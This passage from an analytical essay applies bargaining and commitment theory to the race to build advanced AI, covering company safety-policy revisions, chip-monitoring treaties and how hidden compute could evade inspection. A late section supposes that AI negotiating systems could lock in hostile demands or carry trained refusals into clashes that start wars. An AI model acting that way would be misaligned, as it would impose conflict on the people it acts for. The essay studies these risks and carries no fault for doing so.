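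AI companies can punish a rival for breaking its promises only while the race continues. Askell and colleagues regard a definite endpoint as speculative and think companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, companies can keep punishing a rival that breaks its promises for as long as they stay close to it. If one company pulls far ahead, the others lose most of their power to punish it, although it also has less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

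### When one side is gaining power

A promise can be worthless even if everyone would immediately notice a party breaking it. Fearon showed this for a state whose rival is growing stronger, and Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

Suppose two states divide benefits worth 1 a year. Either can attack at any time. War permanently destroys a share d of the benefits, and the winner keeps all the rest from then on. One state, the rival, would win a war with probability p this year and p + Δ from next year on.

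If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, the rival will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) by fighting and will accept no less, which leaves the declining state at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). The rival could hand over all of this year's benefits as compensation, but a single year matters little to a patient state. The declining state therefore attacks if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d).

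This simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, which means that the shift in power, multiplied by what would survive a war, has to exceed what the war would destroy.

Suppose fighting destroys 20% of the benefits and the rival's chance of winning starts at 0.3.

| Rival's chance rises to | Declining state gets by attacking now | Most it can get by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

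In the first case the declining state attacks, although it can expect only 0.56 from fighting now and its rival only 0.24. Both would do better with a permanent split of 0.60 for the declining state and 0.40 for the rival. The rival would promise to accept 0.40 forever, but the declining state knows that the rival could get 0.56 by fighting next year and so would demand more. In the second case the rival could get only 0.40 by fighting next year, so its promise to accept 0.40 is believable.

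These figures are about as favourable to peace as the model allows, because Powell lets the declining state set the terms. In Fearon's version, the rising state sets them and leaves the declining state only what it could get by fighting. If the rival's chance of winning is 0.5, the declining state would get 0.40 instead of 0.60, and it would attack in this case too.

The states in these models understand each other perfectly. Fearon points out that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. He finds the same fear among German leaders in 1914, who watched Russia's military power grow. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had little reason to keep that promise, and Fearon thinks the deal was so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doubts that this problem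 alone caused the war, though it made Berlin more willing to risk one.

Sometimes making a concession shifts power to the other side. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. An AI agreement could raise the same fear if it required the leading country to reveal its methods or let its rival catch up. Powell's analysis suggests that this problem should prevent a deal only when a concession shifts power by a lot, because a state can usually make small concessions without putting itself at the other's mercy.

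A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, since a state that negotiates gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If fighting destroys 20% of the benefits, no peace is stable under Powell's condition once a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked. A cyberattack that could cripple a rival's data centres without warning might create such an advantage.

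### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, could shift power very quickly. Suppose one country is six months ahead, and AI research doubles in speed for any country whose models reach a certain level. The leader would make a year's worth of progress in the six months before its rival reaches that level. If research became ten times faster, the leader would make five years' worth.

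*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this situation and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches superintelligence. It also identifies private information as a cause, though this bears more on how parties bargain over terms. The risk depends heavily on how much a war would destroy. When the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the declining state attacks only if a war would destroy less than about 29% of the benefits, and a war between nuclear powers could easily destroy more. A state that saw its rival pulling ahead would therefore be more likely to choose something less destructive, such as sabotage or leaving an agreement to race while it still could. Powell's argument also covers these actions, provided that they secure a lasting advantage while reducing the total benefits.

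Some of this acceleration may already have begun. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. METR, which evaluates AI models, had examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the catastrophic risks from those models low but said the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already. This evidence doesn't show how much military or political power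 a faster research programme would bring.

A more gradual shift would be less dangerous. Suppose both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in three equal yearly steps. The rival can leave the declining state all the benefits for those three years. The declining state then waits, because waiting is worth 0.59 a year to it and attacking is worth 0.56. If the rise takes only two years, waiting is worth 0.55 and it attacks. Delaying a sudden jump by three years doesn't help, because the declining state could enjoy the benefits and then attack just before the jump, whereas an attack becomes less attractive each year when power shifts in steps.

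Governments could slow the shift by limiting how much computing power developers devote to AI research, or by making them wait before using a new model to build the next one. Amodei (2026) supports such a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is much shorter than the three years in the example.

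A leading state could also give away some of its new strength. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to do this to avoid being attacked, and he interprets the old European practice of letting rivals make compensating territorial gains as an example. A country leading in AI could let its rival use its models or buy more of its chips. This would reduce the rival's reason to act early, but it would also strengthen the rival in a race if the agreement failed.

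### What AI companies have promised

Company promises raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company can usually rewrite its own policy. Perhaps the most striking one is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the other project had the right values, so it could keep competing without openly breaking its promise.

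OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, is more explicit about rivals. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The public announcement would give critics and regulators a chance to respond, but the policy still allows OpenAI to loosen its standards because of one careless competitor.

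At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. Several of the largest developers published frameworks, but some signatories missed the deadline. Publishing a document requires little sacrifice and is easy to check, so this record is weak evidence of whether the companies would keep the second promise.

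Anthropic has left the most detailed record of changes, in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in its announcements. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, divided models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

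| Version | A main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of every three | Frequent deadlines left too little time for better tests |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk is small |
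| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause whatever competitors do | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in front |

Some of these revisions came just as a promise was about to bind. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first activated it, and lengthened the interval between evaluations after completing one round three days late. Its reasons may still have been good, since a slightly later test can be a better one, but an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether the changes were sensible or merely convenient.

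The most important change came in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models alone, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". The policy itself attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued.

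Anthropic replaced the old promise with conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their models, it promises to delay until it matches their safety.

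A close race in which at least one competitor is careless falls between these two cases. The policy contains no promise to delay in that situation, which is where a promise would be hardest to keep. Anthropic's conditional promises suit an assurance game, but a group of close competitors who all used the same wording could keep their promises and still race. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

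People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers did not adopt similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the post's LessWrong discussion, a critic replied that the old text read as unconditional, and that the company could have included the condition from the start. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety promises.

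That last conclusion goes too far. Anthropic did build safeguards against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it says the old policy pushed it to do so. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing protections when it dropped the pause. Anthropic has also met a public goal it had called non-binding, finishing an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

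But Anthropic describes the cost of its existing safeguards as reasonable, and improving its testing did not require it to let a competitor get ahead. When it gave up the promise to pause, it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore kept promises that were manageable and withdrew a harder one before it had to act on it. We would expect this if company promises change behaviour in small ways but cannot hold back a developer that believes its rivals are racing.

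Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect. Requiring several months' notice would make its promises more useful to competitors, who could respond before a weaker policy took effect. A law would be stronger still, because the company could not repeal it.

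In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but other companies and governments can't observe what he believes, and a company that has invested heavily in AI has reasons not to reach that conclusion.

### What verification could add

Verification makes promises more believable by shortening the time a cheater can expect to go unnoticed. No government has yet tried a full verification system for frontier AI, so the times below are rough estimates based on how each method would work.

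| Method | What it detects | How soon | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring known data centres | Large training runs | Days or weeks | Chips kept elsewhere |
| Searching for hidden chips | Secret data centres | Months or years | Small or well-disguised sites |
| Evaluators inside companies | Dangerous capabilities and broken safety rules | Days for evaluators on site, months for outside reviews | Projects whose owners keep them out |
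| Interviews and whistleblowers | Forbidden research | Whenever somebody talks | Small, loyal teams |

METR's review of Anthropic shows how slow outside evaluation can be. METR saw a private version of the company's risk report and much other unpublished data, and was less confident than Anthropic about the early warning threshold. But it published its review just over 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. In the repeated game, a four-month delay raises the required weight on the next month from 0.5 to 0.84. Evaluators working inside a company, as Amodei now proposes for the whole industry, could notice a problem much sooner.

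The evaluators' independence would still depend on the terms of access. Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's review, though METR could disclose the removal and whether it affected METR's conclusions. Evaluators at one company also can't tell its competitors what is happening in a secret government laboratory.

Monitoring chips is better suited to that problem. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) built a draft treaty around this fact in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

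The treaty would limit training by FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep AI chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper limit in about two years. A hidden cluster of 130 chips, costing roughly $4 million, could reach the upper limit in three months, so inspectors would need to find it before then to prevent the violation. Missing a few small clusters would not necessarily be disastrous, because the models trained on them would not be superintelligent and a much larger cluster would be easier to find.

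To find hidden chips, the coalition would combine sales records, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject a system in which countries declare their own chips, because each side would assume the other was hiding some. After locating the chips, inspectors would still have to find out whether the owner is training a new model or only running an existing one. The treaty would give them continuing physical access at first, while researchers develop tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspectors.

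Better algorithms would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²² in three years, and the 16 permitted chips could train it in about four weeks. A single breakthrough could have the same effect with less warning. The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide. Perhaps thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But a government could protect a small secret team, whose research would leave far less evidence than a data centre.

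The draft treaty also depends on the halt beginning before anyone has trained AI that could substantially automate AI research. After that point, controlling new training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor how people used existing models, which is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025. METR's finding about the July models and Anthropic's announcement in November suggest that it is becoming hard to stop before such AI is trained, if it is still possible.

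More sensitive monitoring also causes more false alarms. In the repeated game, if δ is 0.9 and no false alarms occur, cooperation is worth 200 more to each developer than a permanent race. If there is a 10% chance each month that a false alarm will end the agreement, that advantage falls to about 105. Parties can limit the damage by investigating an alarm before they respond, but if the alarm is real, this gives the cheater more time.

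Verification helps less with the problem that Fearon and Powell describe, because the declining state in their account already knows exactly how fast its rival is growing. Inspectors could confirm that neither side was secretly building up its strength, which might prevent a sudden shift in power. If the treaty allowed a shift, or if one side openly withdrew, inspectors could only report it. Treaty members would then have to respond with sanctions and, if those failed, more forceful ways of disrupting the project.

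How much time other governments would have to stop a country that left the treaty depends on whether members keep their AI chips. A country that still had its chips could withdraw and quickly start training more powerful models. If members had dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, the same country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on benefiting from existing AI, but this would give other governments much less time to respond.

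## Check whether the parties can agree on terms and carry them out

Before developers or governments can keep an agreement, they have to settle what it requires of each of them. They may fail to do so even when several possible deals would leave all of them better off, which is called a bargaining failure. The factory and its neighbour in the Coase example risked this when they haggled over a price.

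### An offer that fails one time in three

Suppose two countries can share benefits worth 100 if they agree to slow AI development. One of them, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and gets 20 if there is no deal. The other country will refuse any offer worth less than what it would get without a deal. The proposer doesn't know that amount and thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60.

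A deal that benefits both always exists, because the two countries can get at most 80 between them without one. The proposer could offer 60, which the other country would always accept, but a lower offer leaves the proposer with more if it is accepted. The other country accepts an offer of x with probability x/60, and the proposer is then 80 − x better off than with no deal. The proposer's average payoff is therefore 20 + x(80 − x)/60, which is highest when x is 40.

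| Offer | Chance that the other country accepts | Proposer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 45 |
| 40 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 50 | 83% | 45 |
| 60 | 100% | 40 |

So the proposer offers 40, and talks fail one time in three, even though neither country has made a mistake. When talks fail, the other country's minimum is 50 on average, so together they lose about 30.

The proposer could raise its offer to 60 after a refusal, but a country that expects this has a reason to refuse 40. Suppose the delay halves the gains from a deal. A country with a minimum of 30 gains 10 by accepting 40 now and 15 by waiting for 60, so it waits. Only countries with a minimum below 20 accept the first offer, so acceptance falls from two in three to one in three.

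A worse outcome without a deal can make agreement more likely here. If the proposer would get 0 without a deal instead of 20, its best offer rises to 50 and talks fail one time in six. If it would get minus 20, it offers 60 and talks never fail. Better information also helps, because a proposer that knew the minimum was no higher than 40 would offer 40 and always succeed.

### Why the parties don't simply reveal what they would accept

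The other country could prevent the failure by revealing its minimum. Besides commitment problems, Fearon's other main explanation for war is private information. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is certain it would win everything, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less. If they shared what they knew about their armies and plans, they could not both stay certain, and they would see a settlement they both preferred to war.

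But each state also wants a large share. It may exaggerate its willingness to fight to win concessions, or hide its strength because an opponent who knew about it could prepare. A state's claims alone therefore convey very little. If the proposer offered more to countries that claimed a minimum of 60, every country would claim 60.

Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not accept Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to give such a warning whether or not it would fight. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warning more convincing by mobilising troops, but that raises the risk of war.

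In talks on AI, the worst terms a government would accept would depend on how well it expected to do in a race. A government that is very afraid of losing control of AI would accept poor terms, so it has a reason to appear calm. A government that is ahead might want to prove it, but the proof could show its rival which methods work. A government's public confidence that it would win the race, or that racing is safe, is therefore weak evidence of what it would accept in private.

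A better negotiating procedure can solve some of these problems but not all. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other, where either might value it more. They proved that no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more, if both must be willing to take part and nobody else contributes money. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* explains that each must receive enough to make honesty worthwhile, and the gains from trade are too small to pay both.

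Suppose the buyer's and seller's values for an object are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each names a price, and they trade at the average of the two prices if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at 50 does best to ask for about 58, and a buyer who values it at 70 does best to offer 55. They don't trade, although any price between 50 and 70 would have suited both. With these strategies, a sale happens only if the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces larger gains on average. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the buyer and seller lose only about 16% of the possible gains. An outsider would have to contribute about 17 to make every worthwhile sale possible.

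The theorem doesn't cover the two countries dividing 100, because they can be sure that some deal benefits both. A mediator could propose 60 for the other country and 40 for the proposer, and both would accept that split, whatever the other country's minimum was. Mediation is therefore most promising where everybody knows that restraint is better for each party than racing. If one side might do better by racing, some worthwhile deals will fail under any procedure, unless a third party adds to what the parties can divide.

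### Conflicts over which agreement to choose

The simple games treat holding back as a single option, but an AI agreement could take many forms. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argued that states usually face both a coordination problem and a prisoner's dilemma, rather than just one. They have to choose among agreements that they rank differently, and then enforce the one they choose.

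The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that conflicts over which agreement to choose are more common than problems of cheating. The standard example of such a conflict is the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Krasner thought the more powerful state tends to get the agreement it prefers. Fearon rejects treating the two kinds of problem as alternatives, but his model supports Krasner on power, because the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer.

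A freeze on AI capabilities would raise this sort of conflict. Suppose one country is ahead, and both are considering two versions of a freeze, with these invented payoffs:

| | Leading country | Lagging country |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 30 |
| Each stops at its own current level | 75 | 40 |
| Both stop at the leader's current level | 50 | 55 |

Two countries may both prefer any limit on AI to no agreement, but the leader wants terms that keep its lead, and the laggard wants terms that give it time to catch up. They could disagree over how to define the limit for the same reason. A cap on the computing used for training would favor the side with more efficient algorithms, while a cap on capabilities would require them to agree on tests. They would also have to decide who acts first, a question that divided the United States and the Soviet Union when they discussed the Baruch Plan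 for atomic energy in 1946.

China might accept a freeze that preserved the American lead if the United States relaxed its export controls and let it buy more advanced AI chips. Fearon doubts that disputes between states are often indivisible, because states can usually add payments or link one issue to another. But more chips would also help China race if the agreement collapsed, which could shift power towards China. An American government might therefore prefer to keep the controls out of the talks, even though including them would give the two sides more to trade.

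Laggards may also need compensation. Suppose a different freeze would give the leader 70 and the laggard only 20, when each would get 30 without an agreement. The leader would have to give the laggard at least 10, and could give up to 40 without ending up worse off than with no agreement. The compensation could be access to the leader's models or a share of its revenue. If the amount depended on how much the laggard expected to lose, the laggard would exaggerate its expected loss.

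When a deal needs the consent of several laggards, each can withhold it to demand more than it would lose. Suppose the leader gains 40 from a freeze that needs the consent of three laggards, each of which would lose 10. The leader could compensate all three and still gain 10. But if each laggard demands 15, the total is 45, and the leader rejects the deal.

### Why a long future can delay agreement

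Developers who expect to deal with each other for years have more to lose by cheating, so a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce. In Fearon's 1998 model, it can also make the agreement harder to reach. Two states prefer different deals, and each waits for the other to give in. While they wait, both miss out on the benefits of cooperating. States that care more about the future value the better deal more and mind the delay less, so they may hold out longer.

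In one of Fearon's examples, a state gains 20% more from its preferred deal than from the other one, compared with having no deal. If both states discount future payoffs by 10% a year, they wait a year on average. His formula gives these results for other discount rates:

| Yearly discount rate | Average wait | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
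| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

These are the slowest equilibria in the model, which also gives the states only two deals to choose from. Fearon acknowledges that when the parties can offer compromises, it is theoretically unclear whether a longer future causes more delay. Long delays can still occur if each side is unsure how much the other needs a deal, because each can hold out to show that it can manage without one.

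The gains from cooperating in an AI race may not last long. Fearon's model predicts that parties will agree sooner in that case, because they would have less time to enjoy any better terms they held out for. If governments expected the race to be over in two years, they would have less reason to haggle, but also less reason to keep their promises.

The danger may grow while the parties negotiate. A leader that believes it can handle the risk may still see little harm in delay, since it keeps improving its models during the talks. A more worried rival loses more with each month of delay and is more likely to give in. The less worried side may therefore get better terms and also have more influence over whether there is a race.

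Fearon cites many studies of negotiations over trade, arms and finance in which disputes about terms caused at least as much trouble as fear of cheating. But he warns that this evidence is biased, because states that expect an agreement to collapse won't bargain seriously over its details. They may not negotiate at all, or may sign something vague for political reasons. The studies therefore don't show that enforcement is a minor problem for AI. A vague declaration on AI safety may even be a sign that the signatories doubt they could enforce anything more precise.

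### Winning acceptance at home

Negotiators who agree with each other may still fail to deliver. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and domestic groups at the same time. Each side has a win-set, his term for the agreements its domestic groups would accept, and a deal is possible only if the win-sets overlap.

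Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are dividing benefits worth 100. Congress would accept any deal that gave the United States at least 40, and the Chinese leadership would accept any deal that gave China at least 45. The American share can be anywhere from 40 to 55. If Congress raises its minimum to 50, the American share has to be between 50 and 55, so a demanding Congress has improved the terms for the United States. But if the Chinese leadership then raises its minimum to 55, no deal is possible.

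A small win-set is useful in bargaining, so negotiators have a reason to exaggerate the opposition they face. During the Panama Canal talks, President Carter warned the Panamanian leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaints about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation".

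A negotiator may also make a sincere promise that people at home refuse to carry out. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress never approved the change. Threatening to punish such negotiators doesn't help, because they already want to comply. Involuntary defection can also be hard to tell from deliberate defection, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

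Ratification in Putnam's sense can happen without a vote or a democracy. The Japanese military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930. A Chinese leader who wanted to limit AI might likewise need the support of the armed forces, ministries and large technology companies. An American president would need two thirds of the Senate for a formal treaty. A less formal agreement would avoid that vote, but the next president could more easily abandon it.

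Domestic politics can also make cooperation easier. At the Bonn summit in 1978, Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and Carter promised to end price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. In each country a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and the summit helped that minority win. Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter decided how to carry out his, with no safeguard if he broke his word. In April 1979 Carter chose to free prices gradually, so that they would reach world levels only by October 1981, after the next presidential election. Putnam still judges that the governments fulfilled virtually all their pledges.

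Officials in Washington and Beijing who already want limits on AI could use each other's demands in the same way. But Putnam thinks the Bonn deal would have failed without support inside each government, so foreign pressure is unlikely to work where hardly anyone in power wants the policy.

### Chief executives and the people who can overrule them

An agreement among four or five chief executives might not be enough to end the AI race, because they would also be playing a two-level game. A chief executive who promised to slow down would need the support of the board, and probably of investors who had paid for rapid growth. Researchers who disagreed could leave for a company that had not signed. An agreement that covered every competitor would be easier for each chief executive to defend than a pause by one company, because investors would worry less about losing customers and staff would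 have fewer places to go.

A formal decision can fail if the people needed to carry it out don't support it, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He was back within days. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, the board failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to review the episode, found that the directors had "broad discretion" to fire Altman but didn't realise that doing so would destabilise the company, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

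According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale's review found that the board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This contradicts one interpretation of the episode, which is that the board tried to put safety before growth and lost, so any chief executive who slowed down would lose too.

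Some of the distrust did involve safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports sworn testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review.

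She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its non-profit origins. A jury rejected the suit (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case did not depend on whether her account was right. thezvi concluded in *OpenAI #12* that Altman's conduct merited his dismissal. WilmerHale found only that his conduct "did not mandate removal", so both judgements could be correct.

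The episode is good evidence that a board cannot always carry out a decision it has the right to make, but much weaker evidence about a pause, because the board had not proposed one. The employees also sided with their chief executive against the board, so a popular chief executive who wanted to slow down might win over employees more easily than a board acting alone.

### Would advanced AI systems always reach a deal?

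Some people hope that AI systems will negotiate better than humans and avoid damaging conflicts. AI systems may have ways to share information that governments lack. In the example with 100 to divide, suppose the other country's system could prove that country's minimum. Countries with a minimum above 40 would prove it and receive slightly more than that minimum. The rest would say nothing and accept the usual offer of 40. Every negotiation would end in a deal, and nobody would have to trust an unproven claim.

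Systems that could read each other's code might also solve commitment problems. Suppose developers A and B face the original prisoner's dilemma once, and each leaves the decision to a program that can read the other's. A submits a program that holds back if B's code is identical to its own and races otherwise. If B submits the same program, both hold back and each developer gets 3. If B submits any other program, A's program races, and B gets at most 1. Neither developer can gain by changing only its own program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium without repeated play or a court.

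Requiring identical code is fragile, since one stray character would start a race. A program that could predict what different code would do might avoid this problem. But today's AI systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, which are much harder to interpret than ordinary code. Each side would also need proof that the system it had inspected was the one its rival would use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that even very intelligent systems could fail to agree. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, the American and Soviet governments both wanted to avoid a nuclear war and still came close to one. According to its essay, making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed peace, because skill at bargaining doesn't determine which of several good deals two parties should choose.

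The two versions of the freeze illustrate the problem. If each country stops at its own current level, the payoffs are 75 and 40, for a total of 115. If both stop at the leader's level, the payoffs are 50 and 55, which are more equal but total only 105. A system trained to seek the largest total would insist on the first version, and one trained to seek equality would insist on the second. If neither gives way, each country gets 30.

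Reasonable systems might agree on a fair rule for choosing terms, but any rule favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the rule too. They might also start with different beliefs about each other, so one could make a serious threat that the other takes for a bluff. These differences could come from something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training.

Humans from different cultures may have a similar problem. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In studies the essay cites, average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. In other games, people from different cultures usually cooperated less with each other than people from the same culture did. The essay treats this as weak evidence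 for its argument, because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

Systems might also lock in demands before learning what the other side has done. Suppose two systems are dividing 100, and each commits to demanding either 60 or 40. If one demands 60 and the other 40, each gets what it demanded. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 and get 50 each. If both demand 60, they reach no deal and each gets 20. In the equilibrium where both systems choose in the same way, each demands 60 a third of the time, so they fail to reach a deal one time in nine.

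A worse clash would make both more careful. If it left each of them with minus 500, each would demand 60 only once in 55 times, and they would clash about once in 3,000. This is a good reason to expect capable systems to avoid most catastrophic conflicts. But it assumes that they weigh the consequences when they choose their commitments. A system could instead learn to refuse unfair offers during training, where refusing had minor consequences, and keep doing so when a refusal could start a war.

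If a system can read its rival's code and sees that the rival is committed to demanding 60, it does best to accept 40. This prevents a clash if one commits first and the other looks before choosing. But it also rewards committing first, so both may hurry to commit without looking. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, developers are much more likely to coordinate when one is clearly ahead, because the follower can adapt to the leader's choices. In a close race, both may lock in their choices before either can see the other's.

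Private information could also persist, because a system may be able to prove how strong it is only by revealing a weapon or a weakness that its rival could exploit. If it keeps the secret and the two sides can't be sure that a deal would benefit both, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it too, however intelligent it is.

The essay suggests that developers should deal with this before their systems have to. People today know less about which arrangement would favour them, so they may be readier to accept any arrangement that prevents a disaster. Developers could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build a single system together, but either plan would require competing developers to agree, which would raise the same disputes over terms. A company might instead sell a bargaining program good enough for most developers to adopt for their own reasons. Their systems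 could then become compatible without any agreement between the developers.

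## Compare past cases of shared danger

Past dangers that threatened all governments offer another way to test the argument from shared interest, but there are enough cases to support almost any conclusion. People who expect coordination on AI can cite the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while those who expect failure can cite the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal that failed to prevent a nuclear arms race. The LessWrong post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* presents the plan as a precedent for superintelligent AI, though its writer is "not entirely sure" which of the plan's lessons matter most.

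A comparison is fairer if we choose cases by the problem the parties faced, before looking at how they ended, and include successes as well as failures. We can then ask which premises of the argument from shared interest held in each case. A failure counts against the argument only if the parties really did share the interest, and a success is weak support for it if they cooperated mainly because of payments, penalties or one country's self-interest.

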